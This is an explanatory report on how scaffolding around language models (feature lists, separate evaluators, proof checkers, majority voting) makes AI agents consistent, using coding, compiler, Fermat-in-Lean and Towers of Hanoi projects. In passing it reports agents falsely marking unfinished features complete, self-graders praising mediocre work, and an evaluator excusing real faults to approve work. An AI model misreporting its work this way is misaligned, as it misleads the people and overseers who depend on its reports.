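# Coherent AI systems built from incoherent models

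## Goals, coherence and the parts of an AI product

An AI product such as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent consists of a large neural network and the ordinary software around it. The network supplies the language and most of the reasoning. The software controls when the network runs, what text it receives and what happens to its output. When such a product works steadily toward a goal for hours, the steadiness may come from the network, the software or both. This matters for a long-standing argument in AI safety, which predicts that capable AI will pursue goals coherently. That prediction could be true of the product without being true of the network inside it.

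The network alone often gives different answers to the same request. In the tests behind Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a language model that anyone can download. They set the software to pick the most likely next word every time instead of choosing at random, but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because a computer that rounds as it adds can reach a different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and here the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic routines to keep the order constant, all 1,000 answers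 were identical, with no change to what the network had learned. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate speed test for work that the standard software did in 26.

An AI product can be reliable even when the model inside it is not. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts. The chance that three attempts in a row all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Suppose the agent repairs faulty programs, and the product runs each program's tests after every attempt and tries again if they fail, up to three attempts in total. The chance that it delivers a working repair is then 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, although the model's success rate per attempt is the same. This second calculation assumes that attempts fail independently and that the tests never pass bad work. Retrying doesn't help with a task that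 the model fails every time.

### Model, scaffold, system

A *model* is the trained neural network alone. It takes an input, returns an output and stops. The *scaffold* is all the code, files, tools and procedures around the model that determine when it runs, what input it gets and what happens to its output. A *system*, which is what a customer buys, is the model and its scaffold together, including any people who review the work.

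Usage in the field is looser than this. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), grew out of one engineer's complaint that nobody at a major conference could agree on the words. It separates the "scaffolding", the instructions and tool descriptions a model works from, from the "harness", the program that runs the loop. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. In this report, *scaffold* covers both parts. There is less disagreement about separating the model from everything else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, a model and a harness.

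### One pass of the agent loop

An *agent*, in this engineering sense, is a system that calls a model, acts on the output and feeds the result into the next call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types a request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold puts this request into a much longer prompt, which also contains general instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, and the user's standing instructions. It then calls the model, which outputs either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as the command that prints the README. If the output is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop stops when the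 model outputs a message with no tool request, which may take hundreds of calls.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the continuity of the task depends on a list that the scaffold keeps. Codex sends the whole list with each call, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The list cannot grow without limit, because every model has a *context window*, a maximum amount of text it can take into account in one call. When the list passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that stands in for the conversation so far and includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

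Most agent products have some version of the following parts.

| Part | What it does in one pass | Common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks the goal into steps and marks off finished ones | A stored plan that the model updates through a tool |
| Memory | Brings earlier steps and saved facts into the next call | The running record, files, a searchable store |
| Tools | Turn the model's text into actions and return the results | Shell commands, web search, databases |
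| Evaluator | Scores or checks a proposed step or a piece of work | Program tests, a second model acting as judge |
| Guardrails | Block or limit actions, whatever the model's output | Sandboxes, folder permissions, budgets |
| Human review | Approves, corrects or rejects work before it takes effect | Permission requests, code review |

These are roles, and one component can fill several of them. The planner and the evaluator are often the same model under different instructions, so the evaluator may share the planner's blind spots. Guardrails, by contrast, can work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Guo and colleagues report a common design principle that the runtime should mechanically enforce any constraint that matters for safety or correctness, rather than rely on the model to follow its prompt. This enforcement protects only the parts of the system it was built to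 cover. In Codex, the sandbox that Bolin describes covers the built-in shell tool, but tools that users connect from outside have to supply their own guardrails.

### The agents of 2023

Loops of this kind reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. Until then a chatbot usually answered one prompt and waited for the next, so the user had to keep track of the goal, judge each answer and decide what to ask next. Two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, automated that role. Within weeks of their release, Fortune (2023) described BabyAGI as software that turned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into an assistant that could complete tasks across the internet. The user supplied a high-level goal, and the program called GPT-4 to split it into subtasks, order them, work on them and judge when each was done well enough. The results were poor at first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety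 Newsletter #2* noted that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes.

Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, from April 2023, pointed out that agents such as AutoGPT took their goals as English text. Somebody had already given AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It failed, but it ran on the same GPT-4 that other people were using to run marketing campaigns, and only the text in the surrounding program differed. Herd's later encyclopedia entry, *Language model cognitive architecture*, says more generally that the model does much of the cognitive work and the other components make the combined system goal-directed.

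A goal written into a program steers the system only if the model tends to follow instructions, which developers train models to do. Early agents also showed that a goal stored as text can get lost. Herd warned that the program might misinterpret the original goal or lose it among the subgoals it generated.

### Two senses of coherence

"Coherent" can mean two things here, and much confusion comes from running them together.

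A set of choices has *preference coherence* if they all fit one ranking, or one utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number). A travel assistant that picks the train over the plane, the plane over the bus and the bus over the train lacks preference coherence, because no ranking fits all three choices. *Behavioural consistency* means doing the same thing in the same situation and keeping to one goal over a long task. A customer-service agent behaves inconsistently if it grants a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday.

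A system can be coherent without behaving the same way every time, or the reverse. If the travel assistant looks up its three circular choices in a table, it will choose the same way every day, but no ranking will fit its choices. If it instead ranks two trains equally, puts both above the bus, and tosses a coin between the trains, one ranking will fit all its choices, but the same request can produce different bookings on different days.

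Researchers have mostly measured behavioural coherence. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent several times on each task, take p as the share of runs that succeed, and score the task (2p − 1)². They call the average score over all tasks outcome consistency. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and Anthropic's 75% agent would score 0.25. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be independent of ability. It doesn't assess the agent's purpose either, and the researchers warn that a consistent agent can still pursue goals its user never intended.

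### The coherence argument

In expected utility theory, an agent assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest average. According to the *coherence argument*, an agent whose preferences break the theory's axioms can be led into sure losses through a series of steps that it accepts individually. Capable agents will tend to avoid sure losses, so capable AI will tend to satisfy the axioms and therefore act as if it were maximizing one utility function.

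The simplest of these traps is the *money pump*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates it with fruit. An agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays a dollar to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again and three dollars less, and a trader can repeat the same swaps.

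How much this shows about real AI is disputed. Exposure to loss does not by itself change an agent's preferences. AI Impacts lists the other conditions: the agent must be able to detect the cycle, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the agent must treat it as a reason to change, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Otherwise, someone with power over the agent, such as its maker, may alter them. For commercial AI, change by the maker, who answers to customers, looks like the most important route.

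### What markets select

Customers bring in the claim under examination, which has three steps.

1. Markets select systems. Customers compare and pay for whole products, so commercial pressure falls on what the product does.
2. A system can be consistent though its model is not.
3. So selection need not reach the model. A maker can meet the demand for consistency by improving the scaffold and leave the model as erratic as before.

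The spread of coding assistants supports the first premise. Rabanser and colleagues observe that these assistants were widely adopted despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect. Customers accepted an unreliable model in a system that included a reviewer. Formal testing also tends to evaluate the whole product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing scheme, recommends running the entire agent repeatedly, though it also calls for recording how often the agent attempted a prohibited action and was blocked. A buyer can learn about the model as well as its guardrails from that figure.

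A large group of customers who compare models and care how consistent they are would count against the premise, and such customers may exist. Many companies build their own scaffold and pay for calls to someone else's model, and Anthropic says that teams with good test suites can move to a new model within days. If these companies chose models for their consistent answers, selection would act on the model directly, but if they choose whichever model makes their own product work best, the market still rewards the system.

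The second premise is only that consistent systems are possible, and the retry calculation already shows this in theory. That possibility would matter little if such systems turned out to be rare or prohibitively expensive, and whole systems are often inconsistent. In the repeated runs of *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once and only 12 of those every time. An experiment that held the model fixed, varied the scaffold and found that consistency hardly changed would be stronger evidence against the premise. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold on each of their two benchmarks and acknowledge that others could give quite different results, so their low scores do not settle how much the scaffold matters. A system may also be consistent only because a human reviewer quietly redoes half the work, in which case the consistency will not last after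 the reviewer leaves.

Customers can see whether a product got a job done, but hardly any will notice that its preferences are circular. Market pressure therefore applies most clearly to behavioural consistency, while the coherence argument concerns preferences. Evidence for the second premise in one sense of coherence does not necessarily support it in the other.

The third step follows from the first two only if makers put their improvements into the scaffold, but they can also put them into the model. According to Hugging Face, many agents are now trained by a program that runs the agent, including its harness, through many tasks, scores the results and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Customers' demand for finished work can therefore shape the model itself. Guo and colleagues use the term *internalization* for a model learning to do what its scaffold used to do. They expect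 models to internalize short stretches of planning and recovery, while the runtime keeps control of access, stored state and safety. This has already happened at least once, with step-by-step reasoning. Looking back on the 2023 post, Herd wrote that such reasoning had worked less well by default than expected, and that improving it took specialized training, as in OpenAI's o1.

The strongest evidence against this step would be a model that, outside its scaffold, holds to a goal better than its predecessors did because its maker trained it for a product. The evidence so far is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found low outcome consistency in all of them, even as accuracy rose. Over the same period, the agents' estimates of their own chances of success became markedly more accurate, which the researchers interpret as a sign that developers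 had trained for it. Consistency may have lagged because scaffolds made up for the lack of it, or because nobody had yet made it a target.

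## Coding and proof agents that keep their goal in files

The agents of 2023 could lose track of their goal among the subtasks they generated. Developers have since moved the goal, the plan and the record of finished work out of the conversation and into files or databases, which the model rereads each time it starts. Two projects built on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, show how much a model that remembers nothing between sessions can do this way. One builds web applications, and the other turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A language model judged whether the web applications were good enough, while a proof checker judged the work on Fermat, and this difference explains much of what went wrong in each project.

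### A list with every feature marked failing

A large application takes more work than fits in one context window, so the scaffold has to spread the job over many sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and forget everything between them. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with a one-line request to build a copy of the claude.ai chat site, it typically failed in two ways. Early on, it tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway through and left a half-written feature without notes. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to run again. Later in a project, a new session would see several working features and declare the job done, because the code of a half-finished application looks much like the code of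 a smaller finished one.

The engineers' remedy was to write down what was missing before building began. In the first session, an *initializer* expands the user's request into a list of features. For the chat site it listed more than 200, each with a description, steps for testing it and a field called "passes", set to false. One feature is that the "New Chat" button starts a fresh conversation, and its test steps include clicking the button and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer also writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress log and makes the first entry in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files. Every later session runs a *coding agent*. The initializer and the coding agent are the same model with the same tools and general instructions, and only their opening prompts differ.

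With the list in place, the model can work on one item in a session instead of attempting the whole application, and the job is unfinished as long as any item is marked false. In the prompt, the engineers tell the model to change only the "passes" field and say that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. They stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, add that the format alone does not prevent a destructive edit. The stored goal is therefore safe only as long as the model follows the instructions in the prompt.

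### One session, step by step

A typical coding session on the chat site runs as follows.

1. The model prints the name of its working folder, the only place where it may edit files.
2. It reads the progress log, the feature list and the 20 latest entries in Git's history.
3. It runs the initializer's script, which starts the application.
4. Through a browser tool it opens a new chat, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives. If an earlier session left something broken, it repairs that first.
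5. It picks the most important feature still marked false and builds only that one.
6. It tries the feature in the browser as a user would, and changes the mark to true if the feature works.
7. It saves the code in Git with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress log. The scaffold then starts another session with an empty context window.

The browser test in step 6 is there because Claude, without explicit instructions, would test pieces of the code or send a trial request to the server, then mark a feature complete even though it did not work for a user. Anthropic reports that browser tools improved the results dramatically, but the model could not see the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that relied on those windows had more bugs. Anthropic published no completion rates or bug counts for this scaffold, so the evidence for it is the engineers' description of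 what failed before and worked afterwards.

### Separating the builder from the judge

In the 2025 design, the model that built a feature also decided whether it passed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. One of its engineers therefore had a separate agent, with its own instructions, judge the work. This does not remove the leniency, because the judge is also a language model and tends to rate language models' output generously. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the agent that built the feature critical of its own work.

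The engineer first tried the idea on web design, where no test can settle whether a page is good. The evaluator scored each page for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, using scored examples that reflected the engineer's own taste, and the generator revised the page 5 to 15 times. In one run, for a fictional Dutch art museum, the generator replaced a polished dark landing page in the tenth round with a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls. The engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs in unplanned ways. For example, the phrase "museum quality" pushed them toward one particular look.

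For complete applications, the engineer used three roles. A *planner* turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It deliberately leaves out technical detail, because a wrong decision at that stage would carry through everything built on it. A *generator* builds one feature at a time in blocks of work called sprints. An *evaluator* then clicks through the running application in a browser and grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any of the four scores falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a report of what went wrong.

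Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator also agree on a contract that defines "done". The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator replies in the same file or a new one, and can object that the scope is too large or the tests too weak. The generator writes no code until they agree. In one project, the contract for a single sprint on a level editor had 27 criteria.

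That project was a program for making retro video games. The engineer requested it in one sentence from Opus 4.5 working alone, and again from the same model inside the three-role scaffold. The single agent's version looked plausible at first and had editors for levels and characters. In play mode, the characters appeared on the screen, but nothing responded to the keys. The connection between the character definitions and the part that runs the game was broken, with no sign of this on the screen.

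Inside the scaffold, the planner expanded the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints, including sound effects and an AI assistant for designing levels. Prabaker and Wilson report that the run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. The game was playable, although the player's character sank into a platform after a jump and one wall was too high to get past. Prabaker and Wilson attribute the difference mainly to the evaluator, which had launched the game and tried to play it. It caught a logic error affecting the delete key, and a mistake in the order of the server's routes that the unit tests had missed.

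This comparison uses one run of each kind, judged by the person who designed the scaffold, and the planner had enlarged the job in one of them. The extra spending also confounds the comparison. For $200 the engineer could have paid for about 20 single-agent runs, one of which might have produced a working game. But someone would have had to play all 20 games to find it, which is work the evaluator does in the scaffold.

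The evaluator needed a lot of human help. Early versions found real faults, then produced arguments that the faults were minor and approved the work. The engineer read the logs, found where the evaluator's verdicts differed from a human's, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Much of the system's steadiness therefore came from a person's standards, written into a prompt. Even after these revisions, the evaluator missed bugs in features buried deep in the application.

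### What newer models made unnecessary

The engineer then removed parts of the scaffold to see which ones still mattered. The first attempt removed much of the scaffold at once. It did not match the earlier results, and it was unclear which of the missing parts had contributed to them. Removing one part at a time was more informative.

| Part | Gap it was meant to fill | With newer models |
|---|---|---|
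| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early as its context filled up | Unnecessary with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Opus 4.5 lost coherence on long builds unless the work came in pieces | Unnecessary with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The generator approved its own faulty work | Still useful on hard tasks, in reviews after the build instead of after every sprint |
| Planner | The generator started without a specification and built less | Still useful |

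A *context reset* clears the context window and starts a new session from a handoff file. *Compaction*, the method Codex uses, continues the same session from a summary. Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it began wrapping up its work as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context window, a behaviour the engineers call "context anxiety". Resets fixed this where compaction did not, but they use extra tokens, add delay and depend on a good handoff file. The behaviour had largely gone when the engineers moved to Opus 4.5, though Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6.

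Opus 4.6 could also build for more than two hours without sprints. In a test with the simplified scaffold, it produced a browser music program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. In its first review, it reported that users could not drag sound clips along the timeline, and in its second, that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator could operate every control but could not hear the music, which the people who listened to it thought was poor.

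These removals count against the idea that a maker will leave the model as it is and improve only the scaffold. Within two releases, the model itself gained some of the ability to keep going on a long task. It has not gained all of it, since Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released in late 2026, still includes advice for turns that end before the work is done. The evaluator was a needless expense for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with work at the edge of the model's ability, which moves outward with each model.

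Storage outside the model also matters because compaction discards material before anyone knows what later steps will need, a problem that better models do not remove. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a permanent log of every event in a session, separate from both the context window and the program that runs the loop. If that program crashes, a new copy retrieves the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also reread the events that led up to a particular action. A poor summary may still mislead it, but the original record survives. The company can replace the program, the machine it runs on or the model, and the task continues from the log.

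### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Some software can be checked much more strictly than by having a model click through a web page. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The work cost just under $20,000, which Carlini estimates is a fraction of what it would have cost by hand.

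No agent was in charge. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, Git forced the later one to choose again. Progress files recorded the state of the work for each new session. Each agent chose its own tasks, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and existing compiler test suites checked the work. Carlini spent most of his effort on these tests and the rest of the environment, because he thought a flawed verifier would lead Claude to solve the wrong problem.

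The arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Hundreds of separate failing tests had given each agent something different to fix, but the kernel was a single large task, so running 16 agents did not help. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and each agent could look for a different bug.

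### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents used the same approach on a far larger task, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that only specialists could check. The agents rewrote the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the work took 11 days and that the proof uses 29,511 theorems. The proof is 13 million lines long, far more than any model can take in at once.

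People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic quotes one such comment, an instruction to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Dozens of agents running a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 wrote everything else, including the thousands of intermediate statements leading to the theorem.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me (Chen, Lu et al., 2026), a platform that researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere had designed for this kind of collaboration. The platform stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can alter a statement after publication. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly may submit a proof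 that relies on several smaller statements, some of them still unproved. Lean checks that the larger statement follows from the smaller ones, and any agent can then work on those still unproved. An agent may also disprove a statement by proving its negation.

The result is a graph with the final theorem at the top and unproved statements along the lower edge. An agent that knows nothing about the project's history can find an unproved statement in the graph and start there. When an agent proves the last unproved statement beneath a theorem, the platform marks the theorem proved, and the change spreads upward. The graph serves the same purpose as the feature list in the coding scaffold, except that agents cannot mark their own statements as proved. Only the platform can do that, after Lean has accepted the proof.

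DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, presents the result as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts support this, but they do not isolate the effect of the graph, because Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and let agents search for existing results in ordinary language.

### How the errors came to light

The model inside this system was often unsure and sometimes contradicted itself. On the eighth day, an agent needed the class number of a certain algebra, a whole number, for a test case. In one stretch of reasoning it suggested 2, changed to 1, noticed that a standard formula did not fit, and went back and forth before settling on 2 by a different argument. Anthropic published selected excerpts, chosen mostly by Claude, so they show the kinds of mistakes that occurred but not how often they occurred.

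Some mistakes were in the plan for a proof. On the third day, one agent's plan relied on the claim that the denominators in a certain family of series stay below a fixed bound. Another agent objected. The first agent worked out an example, found that the denominators grew without limit, and dropped the plan, but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.

Time estimates were wrong in both directions. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but a second agent checked and found that the proof would need one of the deepest results in the project, which the team had estimated would take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and the agents finished it that evening. Later, a step estimated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained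 the difficult part in another form.

False statements could waste more time, because agents might spend days trying to prove them. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, one of these checks found an error in a statement, and within three hours the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

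The same thing happened about an hour and a half before the end. A reviewer had approved a lemma by cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation. That step is not always valid in the lemma's setting, just as two angles can be equal after doubling and still differ by 180 degrees. A second agent objected, and the reviewer rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction.

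None of these mistakes could have made the final theorem appear proved when it was not. A wrong estimate or a bad route affects only what the agents try next. Even if a false statement gets past every reviewer, Lean will not accept a proof of it, so everything that depends on it stays unproved. The reviews saved time, but the system could tolerate an inconsistent model because the proof checker guaranteed correctness.

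### From a mark to a proof

At 10 p.m. on August 17, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. When a team member asked whether the theorem was now formalized, an agent replied that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This caution was justified because Prove2Me checks each statement separately, assuming that the statements it depends on are true. Two statements whose proofs relied on each other could therefore both pass without either being established.

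The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the three standard ones that Lean's main mathematical library uses. Two outside tools then checked the released files. One confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and replayed the whole proof, and the other, an independent version of Lean's checker, accepted every declaration.

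The scaffold kept the proof logically consistent, but the proof is much less orderly as a piece of software, in respects that nobody checked. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the proof, Claude noted that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. The agents had proved each statement in isolation, and the platform rewarded a valid proof whether or not it repeated existing work.

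### A second run with general tools

Three months later Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, and the scaffold sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going.

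A better model partly replaced the specialized scaffold, but the second team also started with much that the first had lacked. It received the final theorem and 59 milestones to prove, the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so much of the planning was already done. The state of the project also stayed outside the model. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in an ordinary database, kept their proofs in Git and submitted them to a grader. The newer agents did not need a storage system designed specially for mathematics. Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and because the model, the starting material and the number of agents all changed together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

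### Work without a proof checker

The Fermat project is strong evidence that a system can keep to one goal for days even when the model inside it is inconsistent. The evidence covers only behavioural consistency, since nobody tested whether the agents' choices fitted a single ranking. It also comes from an unusually favourable field. In mathematics a program can reject every wrong answer reliably and with little compute, so the agents can make as many wrong attempts as the budget allows. The compiler project had checks that were nearly as good, with large test suites and GCC to compare against. Yet near the end of that project new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks. Carlini also warns that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

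Most work has nothing like a proof checker. In the web applications, a language model evaluator made the final judgment, and any fault it overlooked or excused stayed in the product. A feature list doesn't solve this problem. If the evaluator wrongly changes an item to "passes", later sessions will treat the feature as finished, which is the kind of premature conclusion the list was meant to prevent. Running more sessions won't necessarily correct the error, because each one starts by taking the list as accurate.

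A stored goal can also be wrong. Wilson pointed out that the 2025 initializer could write out hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The later planner avoided some of this by leaving technical choices open, but the builder and the evaluator still worked toward its specification, and the scaffold regularly reminded them of it. If the planner had misread the user's request, those reminders would have kept them working toward the wrong goal.

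The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of a set of machine-proved statements faithful to the intended mathematics. The Fermat project largely avoided this problem because its goal fitted on one line, which people could read and a program could compare with a reference version. The intermediate statements did not have to match anyone's intention, as long as the final theorem followed from them.

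For longer specifications, Prove2Me has people check a small core of the main goal, its definitions and the most important milestones. So that people who cannot read Lean can do this, a separate agent translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source. The person then compares the translation with the source and must confirm each statement individually before the platform publishes any of them.

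## A million steps without an error by voting

Where no proof checker can reject wrong answers, a scaffold can still collect several answers from the model to the same question and compare them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that works this way. MAKER made 1,048,575 consecutive moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake, although the model inside it, OpenAI's small and cheap gpt-4.1-mini, gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

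Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to the third peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. Researchers at Apple had already tested leading models on the puzzle, asking for the whole list of moves in one response. The models mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

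### One call for each move

MAKER's scaffold makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no earlier history. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and the scaffold copies that position into the next prompt.

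*One Step at a Time* (2026) distinguishes between advisory and enforced ways of dividing up a task. In an advisory division, the model controls the order of the steps and can depart from the plan. In an enforced one, the surrounding software controls the order. MAKER's division is enforced, so the model cannot skip ahead or declare the job done early, which the coding agents did. It also means that no single call to the model has to keep track of the goal.

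Short prompts also keep the model's earlier output from cluttering its context, which tends to make long responses unreliable. But the model can still make an error on any of the million calls. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect run is 0.999 to the power of 1,048,575, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

### Voting until one answer leads

MAKER therefore samples several answers for each step. Each answer is a vote for a move and the resulting position, and two answers count as the same only if both parts match exactly. MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other.

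Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The right answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. Every sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes exchanged, that ends in a loss. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for every such pair, which gives

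P(step decided correctly) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If all s steps have the same p and their errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is this number raised to the power s:

P(whole task correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, and also to a single step on which the model is usually wrong.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong decision on one step, p = 0.999 | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps, p = 0.999 | Chance of a correct decision on one step, p = 0.4 |
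|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 | 40% |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% | 31% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 23% |
| 5 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | over 99.99% | 12% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10³⁰ | over 99.99% | 2% |

At p = 0.999, increasing the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer. A task a thousand times longer therefore needs a lead only one vote larger, so the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A less accurate model needs more votes, but k grows in the same way. At p = 0.9, each extra vote in the lead makes errors nine times rarer, and a lead of eight gives a 98% chance of completing the million steps.

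Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on about 10,000 random samples before the full run and chose k = 3. They picked gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost for the whole job among the proprietary models they tested, although o3-mini, a more expensive reasoning model, made fewer errors. The full run took at least three answers per step, or more than three million in all. Most steps were settled after three answers, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round.

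### The cost of larger steps

The scaffold could instead have the model generate several moves per call, but an answer would then be correct only if every move in it was correct. At p = 0.999, about 90% of answers with 100 moves would be correct, 37% with 1,000 moves, and one in 22,000 with 10,000 moves. Voting needs several correct answers that match, so the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

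This arithmetic rules out very long answers, but by the same formula, a short answer of ten moves per call would raise the cost of the run by only about 1%. The stronger reason to ask for one move at a time is that p may not stay at 0.999, because models become less accurate as their responses get longer.

### When the model is usually wrong

In the last column of the table, p = 0.4, so the wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct decision from 40% to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2%. A single step like this among the million would cut the chance of a perfect run at k = 3 from 99.9% to about 23%. Raising k would make the other steps more reliable but this one less reliable, because averaging reduces random variation but not bias.

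The threshold of one half applies when there is only one possible wrong answer. If the model's mistakes are spread over many different answers, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more common. Voting therefore works best when the model's mistakes are inconsistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the scaffold will accept it after k votes.

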